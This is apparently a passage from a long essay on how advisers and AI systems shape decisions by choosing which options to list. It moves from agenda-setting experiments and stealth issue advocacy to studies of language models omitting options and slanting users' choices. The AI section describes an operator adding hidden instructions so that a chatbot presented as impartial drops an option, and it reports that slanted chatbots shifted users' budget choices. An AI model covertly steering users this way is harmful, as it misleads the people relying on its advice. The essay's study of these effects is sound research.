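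Michael Levine and Charles Plott, of the California Institute of Technology, tried this on a large flying club they belonged to, which was about to decide which aircraft to provide for its members. According to *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), earlier meetings had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, and members held strong and conflicting opinions about those. The club would decide by majority vote at a single meeting. Levine and Plott had their own preferences about the fleet and an opportunity to shape the agenda.

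In *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions*, an earlier version of the work, Levine and Plott (1975) claimed that the way an agenda groups the alternatives is a major influence on what a group chooses, and that this influence is regular enough for a mathematical model to capture. Their evidence was the club's decision and several series of laboratory experiments. The club's decision is weak evidence by itself, because the club met once under one agenda and nobody can know what the same members would have chosen under another. The laboratory results matter more because experimenters can give different agendas to similar committees. A club member who arranged the agenda to influence the choice while claiming only to organise the meeting would be a stealth issue advocate in the full sense.

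In 1978 they wrote that "within a range of circumstances" it seemed possible to control a group's decision through the agenda alone, but that they did not yet know the limits of that range or the exact principles behind the influence.

The earlier experiments had severely restricted what committee members could say to each other. Several theories and some related experiments had suggested that the agenda would matter less as members talked more. In the nine-member council, for example, talk could easily undo the chair's plan. The three councillors who care most about cost rank the wall last. If they worked out that a vote to leave houses alone would end in a wall, they would vote the other way and get raised houses, their second choice.

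Cohen, Levine and Plott (1978), in *Communication and Agenda Influence*, designed an experiment to encourage discussion, and the agenda was still a predominant factor in the outcome. This suggests that discussion alone may not be enough for a group to see through an agenda. But two of the three researchers had also done the original work, and a laboratory committee differs from a council that knows its chair well and can vote to change the order of business.

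### The top of the list

The order in which options are listed can matter even when nobody votes in stages. A busy councillor might read down the list and stop at the first acceptable policy. With equal weights and a minimum acceptable total of 6, the wall, raising houses and no new spending all qualify, so that councillor would choose whichever of the three is listed first.

Alphabetical order doesn't solve the problem. Buying out homes comes first and fails with 5.0. No new spending comes next and just passes with 6.0, so the councillor stops there and never reaches the policy with the highest total. The adviser who chose alphabetical order may have had no preference among the policies. Some American states rotate the names of candidates on their ballots to share any advantage of being listed first. Councillors comparing four policies probably read more carefully than voters at the end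 of a long ballot, so the effect on them should be smaller. But an adviser who ranks the options also decides which one they read about first.

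## Whether a list of options can be neutral

An adviser who hides the sea wall option could have written a fairer list. Some critics of Pielke's "honest broker" idea doubt that any list can be fair. If they are right, any adviser who claims to be neutral is mistaken or lying, and would do better to state a preference openly.

### A million ways to protect a town

Suppose the flooded town has ten neighbourhoods and the council can apply any of the four policies to each. That makes 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible plans, not counting choices about how high to build or when to start. No council could use a list that long, so someone has to choose which plans to include.

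Bruce Smith, reviewing Pielke's book in Issues in Science and Technology, thought that nobody could present options impartially. He called an adviser with no institutional interest, agenda or prior values "a unicorn". Dotson (2022), in *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, draws on the Yale political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued that no expert has the time, information or value-free viewpoint to identify the correct policy. According to Dotson, even a broker who only lists alternatives must put on "some performance of non-partisanship".

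A broker doesn't need to list every option. A travel website, Pielke's model of a broker, can leave out the route from London to Rome through Sydney, because a traveller who wants a short, cheap journey loses nothing by not seeing it.

The flooded town's adviser can shorten the list in the same way. Raising houses on timber posts scores a point below raising them properly on every criterion, so it can't come first under any set of weights, and the adviser can drop it without harming any council. But each of the four main policies comes first under some set of weights, so removing any of them would take away some council's best choice.

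This method of shortlisting depends on the criteria, though not on the adviser's weights. If the council also cares about how easily it could undo the work, the timber posts may beat the proper foundations on that criterion and return to the list. The critics are therefore right that no list is neutral in every respect. An adviser can still be neutral between the policies, given criteria that the council has seen and accepted.

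### Committees, lobbyists and partisans

Pielke answers the problem of the unicorn by leaving brokering to committees, ideally "legitimate, authoritative bodies" with good links to policymakers. Mark Brown (2008), who reviewed the book in the journal Minerva, gave the US Office of Technology Assessment as an example. *Honest Brokers and Concern Trolls* (2009), a blog post about the book, quotes him as saying that the office's reports set out several possible policies and explained how these bore on disputes about the science and about what to do. Members of such a body don't have to be free of values, as long as their values differ enough for them to notice each other's omissions.

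The office, which Congress closed in 1995, shows that such a body can exist, but not that it improves decisions. Kevin Curry and Susan Clark, reviewing the book in Policy Sciences, criticized Pielke for naming the office and two European examples without showing how any of them had helped. They also asked how committees of brokers would fit into existing political institutions. Pielke quoted this criticism on his blog and called it "well taken" (*Review of The Honest Broker in Policy Sciences*, 2009).

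Pielke accepts that rival advocates sometimes make a broker unnecessary, but Smith has more faith in advocates. At a conference in Washington in 2003, he asked the Republican and Democratic staff directors of a congressional science committee whom they would turn to most often for scientific advice. Both chose their favourite lobbyist. They said lobbyists know the subject, reply promptly and have to be accurate, because false information would ruin their reputations.

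A lobbyist can be accurate and still leave options out, but the staff directors knew what their lobbyists wanted and could call someone from the other side. Calling the other side works only if every serious option has a backer. In the flooded town, building firms might lobby for the wall and a taxpayers' group for no new spending. The families who would gladly sell their homes may never have met each other, so there may be nobody lobbying for buyouts.

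Advocates can also add options. Dotson reports that Greenpeace hired engineers to develop a refrigerator coolant without chlorofluorocarbons. He would like more experts to become what Lindblom called thoughtful partisans, who admit that their work serves some interests but try to help opposing groups solve a problem together. His model is the Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Institute. Firms in the state pay fees for using toxic chemicals, and the institute's scientists help them find affordable, less toxic substitutes. The scientists' preference for safer chemicals leads them to widen the firms' choices. This approach is less useful to a council whose options all make somebody worse off.

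### How sure is sure enough?

A committee still has to decide which options are sound enough to list. The philosopher Heather Douglas argues in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009) that scientists can't make such decisions on the evidence alone. According to Fagan's review of the book, which has the same title, Douglas is arguing against the belief that science can advise policymakers properly only if scientists keep political, ethical and social values out of their reasoning.

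Douglas imagines an air pollutant that is correlated with deaths from respiratory disease, although nobody has found a causal link. If controlling it would be cheap, she thinks that a scientist may acknowledge the uncertainty and still suggest that the evidence is sufficient, because the two possible mistakes have different consequences. Let *p* be the probability that the pollutant kills people, *L* the harm it does if it kills people, and *C* the cost of controlling it. Control is worthwhile if *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. If the harm would be a hundred times the cost, a probability just over 1 percent is enough. If it would be only twice the cost, the probability has to be over 50 percent.

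The same reasoning applies to the word "feasible". Suppose engineers think there is a 30 percent chance that the seabed could support a gate across the flooded town's harbour. An adviser will list the gate if they are more afraid of missing a good option than of wasting the council's time, and the engineers can't tell them which mistake is worse.

*The Myth of Objective Scientists* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2011) is Pielke's review of Douglas's book. He agreed that science can't be value-free, but he thought her advice would make matters worse. If scientists let their view of a policy affect how they describe the evidence, he wrote, "political considerations would thus dictate how we interpret knowledge." He would rather policymakers ask what is known about the health effects at each concentration, or what would happen under each of several regulations. Scientists could then answer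 and state the uncertainty. He called this "value-transparent science".

In the flooded town, the adviser would list the gate and note beside it that there is a 30 percent chance the seabed can support it. That is better than deciding privately whether 30 percent counts as feasible. Douglas's scientist could report the pollutant in the same way. But some probabilities are too small to be worth reporting, so the adviser still has to choose a cutoff.

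Advisers also can't disclose values that they don't know they have. Douglas describes how regulators kept approving diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic oestrogen that doctors recommended for menopause and to prevent miscarriages, after evidence appeared that it was dangerous and didn't work. A belief that female hormones were good for women influenced the regulators. They probably thought this was a medical fact, so a rule requiring them to declare their values might not have exposed it.

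### False balance

Jasanoff makes almost the opposite complaint in American Scientist. She argues that when people are bitterly divided over values, experts sometimes serve the public better by narrowing the options. In Britain, the Warnock Commission's 1984 report proposed allowing regulated research on human embryos only up to 14 days. Jasanoff says many people believe this limit served both science and the public. The commission narrowed the choice openly, and Parliament then had to pass a law. It would have been stealth issue advocacy if the commission had claimed that biology alone set the limit.

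Jasanoff also mentions the teaching of evolution in public schools, which is a harder case for Pielke. If an adviser tells a school board that it can teach either evolution or creationism, or both, the board may think that the evidence supports the two equally. This is false balance, in which a weak position gets the same standing as a strong one. An adviser who thinks a wider list is always better would help industries that exploit false balance. From the 1950s, for example, American tobacco companies paid for research and publicity to persuade smokers that the link with cancer was still in doubt.

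Honest brokers can avoid much of this by separating policies from claims about their effects. A legislature can choose to leave cigarettes unregulated, so that policy belongs on its list, along with an estimate of how many people will die. The claim that smoking may be harmless does not belong there, because the evidence refutes it. Similarly, if some residents of the flooded town believe that an offshore sandbank will stop the floods, they favour no new spending, which is already on the list. Their belief is no reason to raise that option's safety score above 1.

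This doesn't remove the danger completely, because a place on the list suggests that somebody took the option seriously. "Wait for more research" is a genuine policy, and it suited the tobacco companies well. It would look moderate if listed between a ban and no action, so the adviser would have to say what harm the delay would do.

Jasanoff defends the climate scientists whom Pielke criticises for backing the Kyoto Protocol too eagerly. She argues that a treaty keeps countries talking and that its terms can change, so backing one proposal now can leave more options open later. That is a good argument for supporting Kyoto, but a political one. Scientists who accept it can say so instead of telling the public that the science requires the treaty.

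Jasanoff would prefer experts to act as "honest brokers of scientific alternatives", who disclose the limits of what they know and leave policy to others. But the official replacing the Thames Barrier needed someone to say which barriers engineers could build, as well as rival estimates of sea-level rise. In a later essay, she calls for more inclusive ways of framing policy questions and more attention to dissenting views, which would give people outside the expert group a chance to suggest options.

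### When an omission is legitimate

Since every usable list leaves something out, advisers need a way to tell a fair omission from a slanted one. One possible standard is that advisers may leave out an option if they state a reason that its supporters could check, even if those supporters would not accept that reason. A tobacco company, for example, could read the studies linking smoking to cancer and still dispute them.

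| Kind of option | Example in the flooded town | Adviser's reason | How a supporter could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physically impossible | A tank under the park to hold the floodwater | The tank would be too small | Repeat the calculation |
| Illegal | A wall through a nature reserve | The law forbids building there | Read the law |
| Unpopular | Buying out homes | Residents would object | Read a survey, if there is one |
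| Unfamiliar | A gate across the harbour mouth | Often none | There is nothing to check |

Suppose a flood brings 2 million cubic metres of water and the park covers 40,000 square metres. The tank would have to be 50 metres deep to hold it all. If builders hit hard rock at 10 metres, it can hold only a fifth of the water. Anyone with a map and the geological records can confirm this. But a supporter might reply that a tank of that size would cope with small floods or allow the town to build a lower wall. The adviser should therefore say only that the tank can't solve the problem on its own.

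A law may rule out an option for one decision maker but not for another. A town council can't change national law, so its adviser can reasonably leave out a wall that would illegally cross a reserve. A minister who could propose an amendment would want to know about that option. The adviser should therefore name the law and say who could change it or grant an exemption.

The standard is too weak because it lets an adviser omit an option for being unpopular. If a survey finds that 70 percent of residents oppose buyouts, the adviser can give that as the reason for omitting them and any supporter of buyouts can read the survey, so the omission passes. Yet part of the job that residents elected the councillors to do is to decide whether to do something unpopular. The council might also win people over by offering more for their homes. Edmunds and the other British modellers neglected lockdowns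 partly because they weren't sure that such measures were politically acceptable, a judgement that ministers should have made. The standard should also require that the reason is not a judgement that belongs to the decision maker. The adviser can list buyouts and put the survey result beside them. The same goes for an option that the adviser considers too expensive, unless the council has set a budget.

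An adviser who knows about the harbour gate might leave it out because no town nearby has one. A supporter of the gate can check that reason and reply with examples from abroad. More often, the adviser has never thought of a gate. Nobody can give a reason for leaving out an option they haven't heard of, and the town may have no supporter of gates to complain, so the standard can't catch this kind of omission. At most, the adviser can say where they looked, so that readers can see that nobody consulted an engineer who builds gates.

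An adviser could also give a true, checkable reason for every omission and still slant the list by applying those reasons unevenly. An adviser who leaves out the gate because no nearby town has one should also leave out raising houses if no nearby town has done that. The gate's supporters can find such inconsistencies by checking each reason against the options that stayed on the list.

Experts can explain why they left plans out without giving a separate reason for each one. An engineer might say that a wall protecting one low neighbourhood is useless if water can come in through the next. That one reason could rule out thousands of plans, and a resident could check it against a map of the town.

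### Stating a preference instead

An adviser who doesn't want to meet this standard could stop claiming to be neutral and say which policy he or she prefers. In *The Most Important Questions for Scientists to Ask About Advocacy*, a summary of a lecture in Leipzig, Pielke calls it trivial to ask whether scientists should advocate ("Yes, of course they should!"). He wants them to ask instead why, how and with what consequences.

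Lackey, who first complained about stealth policy advocacy in fisheries biology, takes a stricter view. In *Scientists and Democracy* (2008), he praised Pielke's book but concluded that democracies need "relevant, policy-neutral, understandable science" from scientists.

If advisers declare a preference, the council knows to look for gaps in their list, although the gaps remain. If they don't, an opponent may attribute a preference to them. In 2009 the journalist John Tierney used Pielke's term to ask whether President Obama's scientific advisers could be "honest brokers". *Honest Brokers and Concern Trolls* objected that Pielke's book, published in 2007, could just as well describe the Bush administration. Pielke had criticised one of the advisers, the environmental scientist John Holdren, for saying that exposing Lomborg's errors was "not a political act but a scientific duty". Jasanoff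 thinks Holdren may have been defending the balanced judgement of expert committees against one man's idiosyncratic views.

Pielke is also a party to some of these disputes, including those over extreme weather, the origins of Covid-19 and transgender women in sport. He told the Free Mind Podcast that he takes "a lot of heat" for his work but feels good about its accuracy. By his own account, though, accuracy wouldn't be a good defence against a charge of stealth advocacy, because an expert can covertly promote a preference without misstating a fact.

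### What openness costs

Pielke admits that open advocacy can make people trust scientists less. In the same interview, Matt Burgess asked him to imagine that scientists still leaned heavily to the left but were all explicit about their values. Pielke replied that people who don't share those values would wonder why they should trust the scientists. He compared such scientists to a doctor who greets him by saying he loves a particular drug and gives it to all his patients. If Pielke is right, advisers who want to be trusted have a reason to hide their views.

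*Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (2025) reports a survey of 71,922 people. In most of the countries, most people trusted scientists and wanted them to engage more in policymaking. In a survey of Americans cited by Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026) in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, 67 percent of Democrats but 35 percent of Republicans agreed that scientists should take an active role in policy debates.

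John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University ran an early experiment in the summer of 2014 and published it in 2017. As a co-author explains in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*, they asked more than 1,200 American adults to read a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr. Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts. The post had six versions, which differed in their degree of advocacy. According to ScienceBlog's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists*, five of the six did not harm his credibility or that of his colleagues, and the exception was a version that called for building more nuclear power plants.

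The experiment could easily have missed a small effect. If the researchers divided participants evenly, about 200 people read each version. With groups that size, they would detect a difference of 0.15 standard deviations (roughly a fifth of a point on a typical seven-point scale) only about a third of the time.

Thürmer and colleagues found an effect of about that size. In their first experiment, 491 Americans each read statements by two environmental scientists. One was an activist who attended rallies and wrote to politicians, and the other gave public talks and interviews. Participants rated the activist as slightly less competent and more hypocritical, but no less persuasive. In the second experiment, with 636 Americans, one scientist had recently been arrested while blocking a railway and the other only taught and did research. Participants again rated the activist as less competent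 and more hypocritical, and they also trusted the activist's field less.

The first experiment is closest to the choice a stealth advocate faces. Both scientists hoped their research would encourage people to recycle or save energy, but the one who wasn't an activist added, "I convey my findings as a neutral expert." That scientist did slightly better. The activist also differed in other ways, such as attending rallies and seeing no strong divide between research and politics, so the difference can't be attributed to the claim of neutrality alone.

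*Out of the labs and into the streets*, a study of 2,856 Americans, does not contradict this, although Euronews (2025) reported its finding that an environmental scientist's involvement in a protest did not appear to affect trust in that scientist or in environmental science. Thürmer and colleagues point out that the study compared a scientist who joined a protest with one who only endorsed it. Both had taken a side, so the comparison can't show how taking a side affects trust. The study also found no change in support for oil and gas drilling, so speaking up had not advanced the scientists' policy aims.

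Milder advocacy may even increase experts' credibility. Thürmer and colleagues describe an experiment in which climate scientists gained credibility when they wrote opinion articles suggesting education campaigns, but not when they recommended regulation.

The largest loss of trust came when a journal endorsed a politician. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, which collected 4,260 responses, Zhang (2023) randomly chose some participants to learn that the journal had endorsed Joe Biden. The news greatly reduced Trump supporters' trust in Nature, and they asked for far fewer of its articles on vaccines. Among Biden supporters, any gain in trust was small and mostly not statistically significant. The endorsement barely changed participants' views of the candidates.

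In *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise During COVID-19"*, Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024) confirmed that Trump supporters lost trust in Nature, but found weaker evidence that they lost trust in scientists generally. Endorsing a presidential candidate is much more partisan than giving an opinion on a sea wall, so the engineer advising the flooded town should expect a smaller reaction.

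In these studies, scientists who stated their preferences openly usually lost little trust but rarely gained any, and in Zhang's experiment the people who lost trust were those who disagreed. An adviser to a divided council therefore has a modest incentive to claim neutrality. If being exposed would lose the adviser ten times as much trust as an honest declaration, hiding a preference is worthwhile only when the chance of exposure is below one in ten. The chance may often be that low, because people rarely notice a missing option.

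None of these researchers told participants that an apparently neutral scientist had been hiding a preference, so it is unknown how much harm exposure would do. One of Zhang's results, which Papadopoulos and colleagues summarise, hints that the harm could be large, since the endorsement did more damage among people who had thought Nature unlikely to endorse a candidate.

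## How an AI system comes to narrow the options it lists

A clerk in the flooded town who doesn't want to wait for an adviser can ask a language model, an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and writes answers to questions. The model has no shares in a building firm and no career to protect, but it can still leave buyouts off its list of options.

### A list without a catalogue

When the clerk asks what the town could do about flooding, a model without a search tool writes its answer a word or part of a word at a time, choosing each by how likely it is to follow the question and the words already written. It doesn't look the options up or select them from a longer list that the clerk could ask to see, and it may give different options if asked the same question an hour later.

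Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, call language models that recommend brands "emergent choice architects". A choice architect arranges the options that people see, as a supermarket manager does when stocking shelves. A soup brand's manager can check a shop's shelf by looking at it, but to find out what a model recommends, the manager has to ask it many times and count its recommendations.

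The researchers listed brands of cordless drills, hiking jackets, coffee makers, cat food and boat cruises, mainly from market data, so that they could see which ones the models missed. They then sent the same request 40 times to each of six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, asking for up to five brands and no explanation, with web search off.

All 240 lists of drills included the same five brands: DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi. Craftsman and Black+Decker, both large and established, never appeared. L.L.Bean was also missing from every list of jackets, and Philips from every list of coffee makers.

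The models could still produce the missing names. When the researchers described shoppers and their needs, such as a hobbyist who watches YouTube tutorials and builds things at weekends, Craftsman appeared in 35 percent of the lists and L.L.Bean in 5 percent. When they used phrases from the brands' own marketing, the figures rose to 81 and 89 percent, but a shopper who knows those phrases has already heard of the brand.

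### Six ways to lose an option

Several things can narrow a model's list, and the evidence for them varies a good deal.

| What narrows the list | How the clerk might never hear of buyouts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | People write far more about sea walls | Indirect |
| Human ratings | Raters slightly preferred answers that kept residents in place | Good for opinions, none for lists of options |
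| Refusal rules | The model avoids the subject of moving people out of their homes | Good for whole answers, none for single options |
| Short answers | The answer stops after three policies | Mostly arithmetic |
| The user's question | The clerk asked whether to build a wall or raise the houses | Indirect |
| The operator's instructions | A building firm runs the chatbot and wants the wall | Good that it can work, none on how often it happens |

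Options that appear often in an AI system's training text seem likely to crowd out the rest. In the brand study, the best predictor of a brand's prominence was how often people searched for it on Google, followed by how much they discussed it online, though these are only correlations. Fame alone didn't explain the lists. Disney Cruise Line scored well above Viking on a standard measure of how readily a brand comes to mind, but the models almost never recommended Disney and always recommended Viking.

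In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, Lucau and Voicu (2026) gave six models 15 real Romanian law proposals and asked them to write the most likely official justification for each. The models did well on routine bills, such as those that put European Union directives into national law. For politically unusual proposals they invented plausible reasons, which Lucau and Voicu attribute to gaps in the training text. If they are right, a model is also likely to handle a rarely tried policy badly, such as a gate across the town's harbour. But Lucau and Voicu didn't ask the models for alternatives to the bills.

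**Human ratings.** After a model has learned from text, companies usually train it further on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, set out the standard formula for the result. After ideal training, the probability of an answer *y* is proportional to

*p*(*y*) × e^(*βr*(*y*))

Here *p*(*y*) is the answer's probability before this training, and *r*(*y*) is its score from a second model trained on the ratings. *β* is higher when the training holds the model less closely to its earlier behaviour.

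Suppose the model at first mentions buyouts in half of its answers, and 55 percent of raters prefer an answer without them. A common way of turning ratings into scores then gives answers without buyouts a score higher by ln(55/45), or about 0.2. If *β* is 1, the trained model leaves buyouts out of 55 percent of its answers, the same as the share of raters who prefer that. At higher values of *β*, this narrow majority almost removes the option, since the model leaves buyouts out of 88 percent of its answers if *β* is 10 and 98 percent if *β* is 20.

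The starting probability also matters. Suppose the model starts out mentioning buyouts in 1 percent of its answers, and 60 percent of raters want to see them. With *β* at 1, buyouts rise to just 1.5 percent. An option that starts at zero stays there, whatever the raters prefer. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case "preference collapse" and found it in two small models that are now old. Raters may not even favour the rare option, because according to research cited in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), they tend to prefer answers that the model already found likely, even when the alternatives are equally correct.

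Dierking and colleagues tested the effect by training three models towards one side of a disagreement about values, such as individualism against collectivism. With the simplest training method, the models soon took the trained side on nearly every new question. The effect also spread to questions about work and family, which the training had left out. The models became worse at taking the other side when told to, mostly because they could no longer tell which answer belonged to that side. So a clerk who asks outright for the opposing view may not get a good version of it. The researchers say their setup doesn't represent the models people use, whose training combines many aims.

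Training doesn't always narrow a model's answers. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed an open family of models, Olmo 3, through its training and found that the same method affected variety differently depending on the data. None of these studies counted the options within a single answer. Raters might well reward long lists for looking thorough, in which case training would make the lists longer.

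Companies also train models to decline some requests. When *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeated four studies of how people's loyalties bias their reasoning, only three models gave enough responses in all four. Someone asking for options would notice a refusal, but not a list with one item missing. A rule against helping people take illegal drugs could plausibly also keep supervised injection rooms off a list of drug policies, but the replication didn't look for such omissions.

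**Short answers.** Bina, Luong and colleagues (2025), in *On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation*, counted well over 100 climate and sustainability policies open to American local governments. An answer that lists five of them has a coverage (the share of a reference list that it includes) of less than 5 percent. Such a shortlist would be fair if the answer gave reasons for it, but a brief answer seldom explains what it left out. Bina and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing the policies themselves and asking GPT-4 only to score them. In the brand study, the researchers set the limit of five, and a longer list of drills might have included Craftsman.

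A model may adopt the view or framing in a user's question. *OMIT the Action* (2026) cites earlier studies of models that agree too readily with their users. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) placed a Reddit user's opinion in the text a model read before making a choice. Replacing that opinion with its opposite changed the probability of a given choice by 56 percentage points on housing, 40 on energy and 28 on work. The models chose from fixed options, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would list fewer options for a clerk who says the council favors a wall.

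**The operator's instructions.** A company or public body that builds a model into its own service, called an operator, can add instructions that users never see. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (Halimeh, Jannach and Müller, 2026) showed that such instructions can influence choices without changing the options. In the study, 529 people chose an instant coffee or a hotel, with a model-written explanation beside each item. Plain facts about sustainability left choices essentially unchanged. When the researchers told the model to frame those facts persuasively, 69 percent chose a sustainable item, and when the model mentioned what other people choose, 67 percent did.

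An operator could remove an option by adding one line to the chatbot's instructions. If the operator also presented the chatbot as impartial, this would be stealth issue advocacy in the full, deliberate sense. The other five causes can narrow the options without anyone wanting a particular outcome.

### Breaking out of an either-or question

The clerk might ask, "Should we build a sea wall or raise the houses?" A good adviser would answer and then mention buyouts. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, studied whether models can find such options. They collected 307 dilemmas with two courses of action each, about half based on film plots and half on decisions an AI system might face. They then added a compromise between the two and a "reframed" option that changed the terms of the conflict, for example by bringing in someone the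 dilemma had ignored.

People chose an added option in about 60 percent of the dilemmas, and the compromise was often more popular than either original option. The 15 models chose an added option 41 percent of the time when people had written it and 82 percent of the time when GPT-5 had. People chose the two kinds at almost the same rate. The comparison is rough because GPT-5's options belonged to different dilemmas from the human-written ones, but models may favour options written the way models write.

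Evaluators also preferred options written by three of the models to those written by graduate students and graduates. In head-to-head comparisons of compromises, each model won 57 or 58 percent of the time and the people won 29 percent. The gap was smaller on feasibility, where GPT-5's reframed options won 44 percent of comparisons, people's won 43 percent and those from Qwen, a Chinese model, won 34 percent.

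In this test the researchers told the models to write a compromise or a reframed option. They didn't test whether a model offers one to a user who asks only about the original two, which is what the clerk needs it to do. Still, the result agrees with the one on drills. A model that leaves an option out can often supply it when asked in the right way.

### From drills and dilemmas to policy

A model lists policies the same way it lists drills, so it can leave out a well-known policy for no apparent reason. The rates found for drills don't carry over to policies, though. The researchers asked for bare names, whereas an answer about flooding would normally explain each policy, and many services now let the model search the web. Policies also differ from each other more than drills do. A shopper who isn't told about Craftsman can still buy a drill, but a council that never hears of buyouts misses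 a whole type of policy. On the other hand, naming one policy of each type may be easier for a model than recalling a tenth drill brand. Only tests on policy questions can show how often models leave policies out, and researchers have begun to run them.

Moral dilemmas are closer to policy because values conflict in both. But each added option was only about 25 words long, and evaluators judged it as a piece of writing. A compromise that reads well may be illegal or cost more than the town can afford.

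### An adviser without an agenda

Lucau and Voicu contrast a legislator, who can look at a human adviser's record, affiliations and political commitments, with a model's user, who can't inspect the model's training text or the aims of its later training. The model's leanings may also change from one version to the next.

A model may seem neutral without ever saying it is, because its tone is even and people commonly believe that a machine has nothing to gain. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that people resist moral persuasion partly because they suspect a hidden motive, and that they are less likely to suspect one in a model. But they also acknowledge that many people distrust advice from machines, especially about morals.

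People who don't suspect a motive are also less likely to check for missing options, and a model may have no consistent bias for them to find. For example, it could leave out buyouts when asked about floods and the cheapest policy when asked about schools.

One model can also repeat an omission in millions of conversations. Suppose 100 towns each hire an adviser, and each adviser has a 30 percent chance of overlooking buyouts. About 30 councils won't hear of buyouts from their advisers, but they may learn about them from the other 70 towns. If all 100 towns ask the same model and it omits buyouts every time, they can't learn about buyouts from each other. A model that omitted buyouts at random in 30 percent of its answers would do no more harm than the human advisers, so the danger depends on how consistently the model omits an option. With drills, the omission happened every time, and asking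 a rival company's model wouldn't have helped.

A model without hidden instructions has one advantage over a human adviser who left out the sea wall on purpose. It has no reason to give a grudging answer when the council asks what else is possible.

### Whether readers are steered

A narrowed answer matters only if people act on it. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested whether a slanted model changes political decisions. They gave 299 Americans, about half Republicans and half Democrats, a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Hidden text before each message made the model liberal, conservative or neutral. Participants knew only that they would be using AI language models.

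In one task, participants gave their opinion on two obscure topics, such as covenant marriage (a form of marriage that is harder to end), before and after talking to a model. On topics that conservatives usually favour, Democrats who talked to the conservative model had about 2.7 times the odds of moving further in a conservative direction, compared with those who talked to the neutral model. On topics that liberals usually favour, the conservative model lowered support in both parties, while the liberal model had no more effect than the neutral one. The neutral model had already moved both parties towards the liberal side without being instructed to.

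In the other task, each participant played a mayor dividing money among public safety, education, veterans and welfare. They proposed a split, discussed it with the model and then chose a final split. The table gives the average change in each share of the budget, in percentage points, for the two groups whose splits changed most.

| Group | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
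| Democrats with the conservative model | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans with the liberal model | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

In both groups, about $8.40 of every $100 moved in the direction the model favoured, after a conversation that was typically only a few messages long. Just over half of the people with a slanted model recognised its bias, and they moved about as much as those who didn't. That comparison is weak because the groups were small and the researchers couldn't randomly assign who noticed the bias.

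The slanted and neutral models used much the same persuasive techniques but emphasized different aspects of the budget, with the conservative model focusing on security and the liberal one on fairness. This resembles changing the weights in the flooded town's table, since repeatedly mentioning safety makes it count for more.

The experiment measured opinions only immediately afterwards, and it used a model far weaker than current ones. To study how long an effect can last, Lyu and colleagues built one chatbot that argued from moral rules and another that argued from consequences. In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone, discussed them with one of the chatbots a week later, and judged them alone again after two more weeks. Their judgements moved towards the chatbot's morality and were still closer to it at the end than at the start, although the effect of the rule-based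 chatbot had partly faded.

A second experiment, with 274 Americans, added 11 proposed policies on subjects such as abortion, vaccination and guns, which the chatbots never mentioned. People who had talked to the rule-based chatbot became more attached to moral rules, and greater attachment went with a lower intention to vote for each of the 11 policies. The chatbot that argued from consequences had no significant effect of this kind. These results cover only the chatbots' influence through people's moral outlook, so they don't show that the rule-based group opposed the policies more overall. If the same happened in the flooded town, it would help the option of no new spending.

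### The missing experiment

None of these experiments tested omission by itself. The mayors in Fisher and colleagues' experiment always saw all four budget headings, and Halimeh and colleagues deliberately kept the options the same. The slanted models' answers contained arguments for a position, but an answer that leaves out buyouts may contain no slanted statements.

Choi and colleagues came closest, because people judged the same dilemmas with two options and with four. About 60 percent of the choices went to options missing from the shorter version, so leaving options out can change the result when people must choose from the list. But the participants were answering a survey and couldn't propose their own options, whereas a clerk can remember what the next town did or ask the model for more.

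A direct test would give two groups of councillors the same model's answer about floods, but with buyouts deleted from one group's copy. Both groups could write in policies or ask further questions. If the group that wasn't shown buyouts often came up with them anyway, omission would matter less than the theory suggests. The study would also have to vary how familiar the missing policy is, because councillors are much more likely to think of a sea wall themselves than of a gate across the harbour.

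## What AI systems leave out when tested

To find out what a language model leaves out, a researcher needs a list of what it could have included. The researcher then counts how many items on the list appear in the model's answer.

### Coverage and validity

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of research on how models handle disagreement, set out two measures for such a comparison. Let *r* be the number of options on the reference list, *a* the number in the answer, and *m* the number that appear in both. Then

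coverage = *m* / *r*

validity = *m* / *a*

Suppose the reference list for the flooded town has 10 options, and a model names six, four of which are on the list. Its coverage is 4/10, or 0.4, because it missed six of the listed options. Its validity is 4/6, or about 0.67, because two of the options it named are not on the list.

An answer can easily score well on one measure and badly on the other. An answer that names 60 policies, including nine from the list, has a coverage of 0.9 but a validity of 0.15, and the council would have to read through 51 others to find the nine. An answer that names only the sea wall has a validity of 1 but a coverage of 0.1.

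Near-duplicate options can inflate both numbers, just as they pad an adviser's list. If two of the four matches in the example were proposals to raise the houses by slightly different heights, the answer would cover only three distinct options. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend removing duplicates before counting. The researcher also has to match options by meaning, since the same policy may appear as "buying out homes" in one answer and "voluntary acquisition" in another.

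### The adviser's power again

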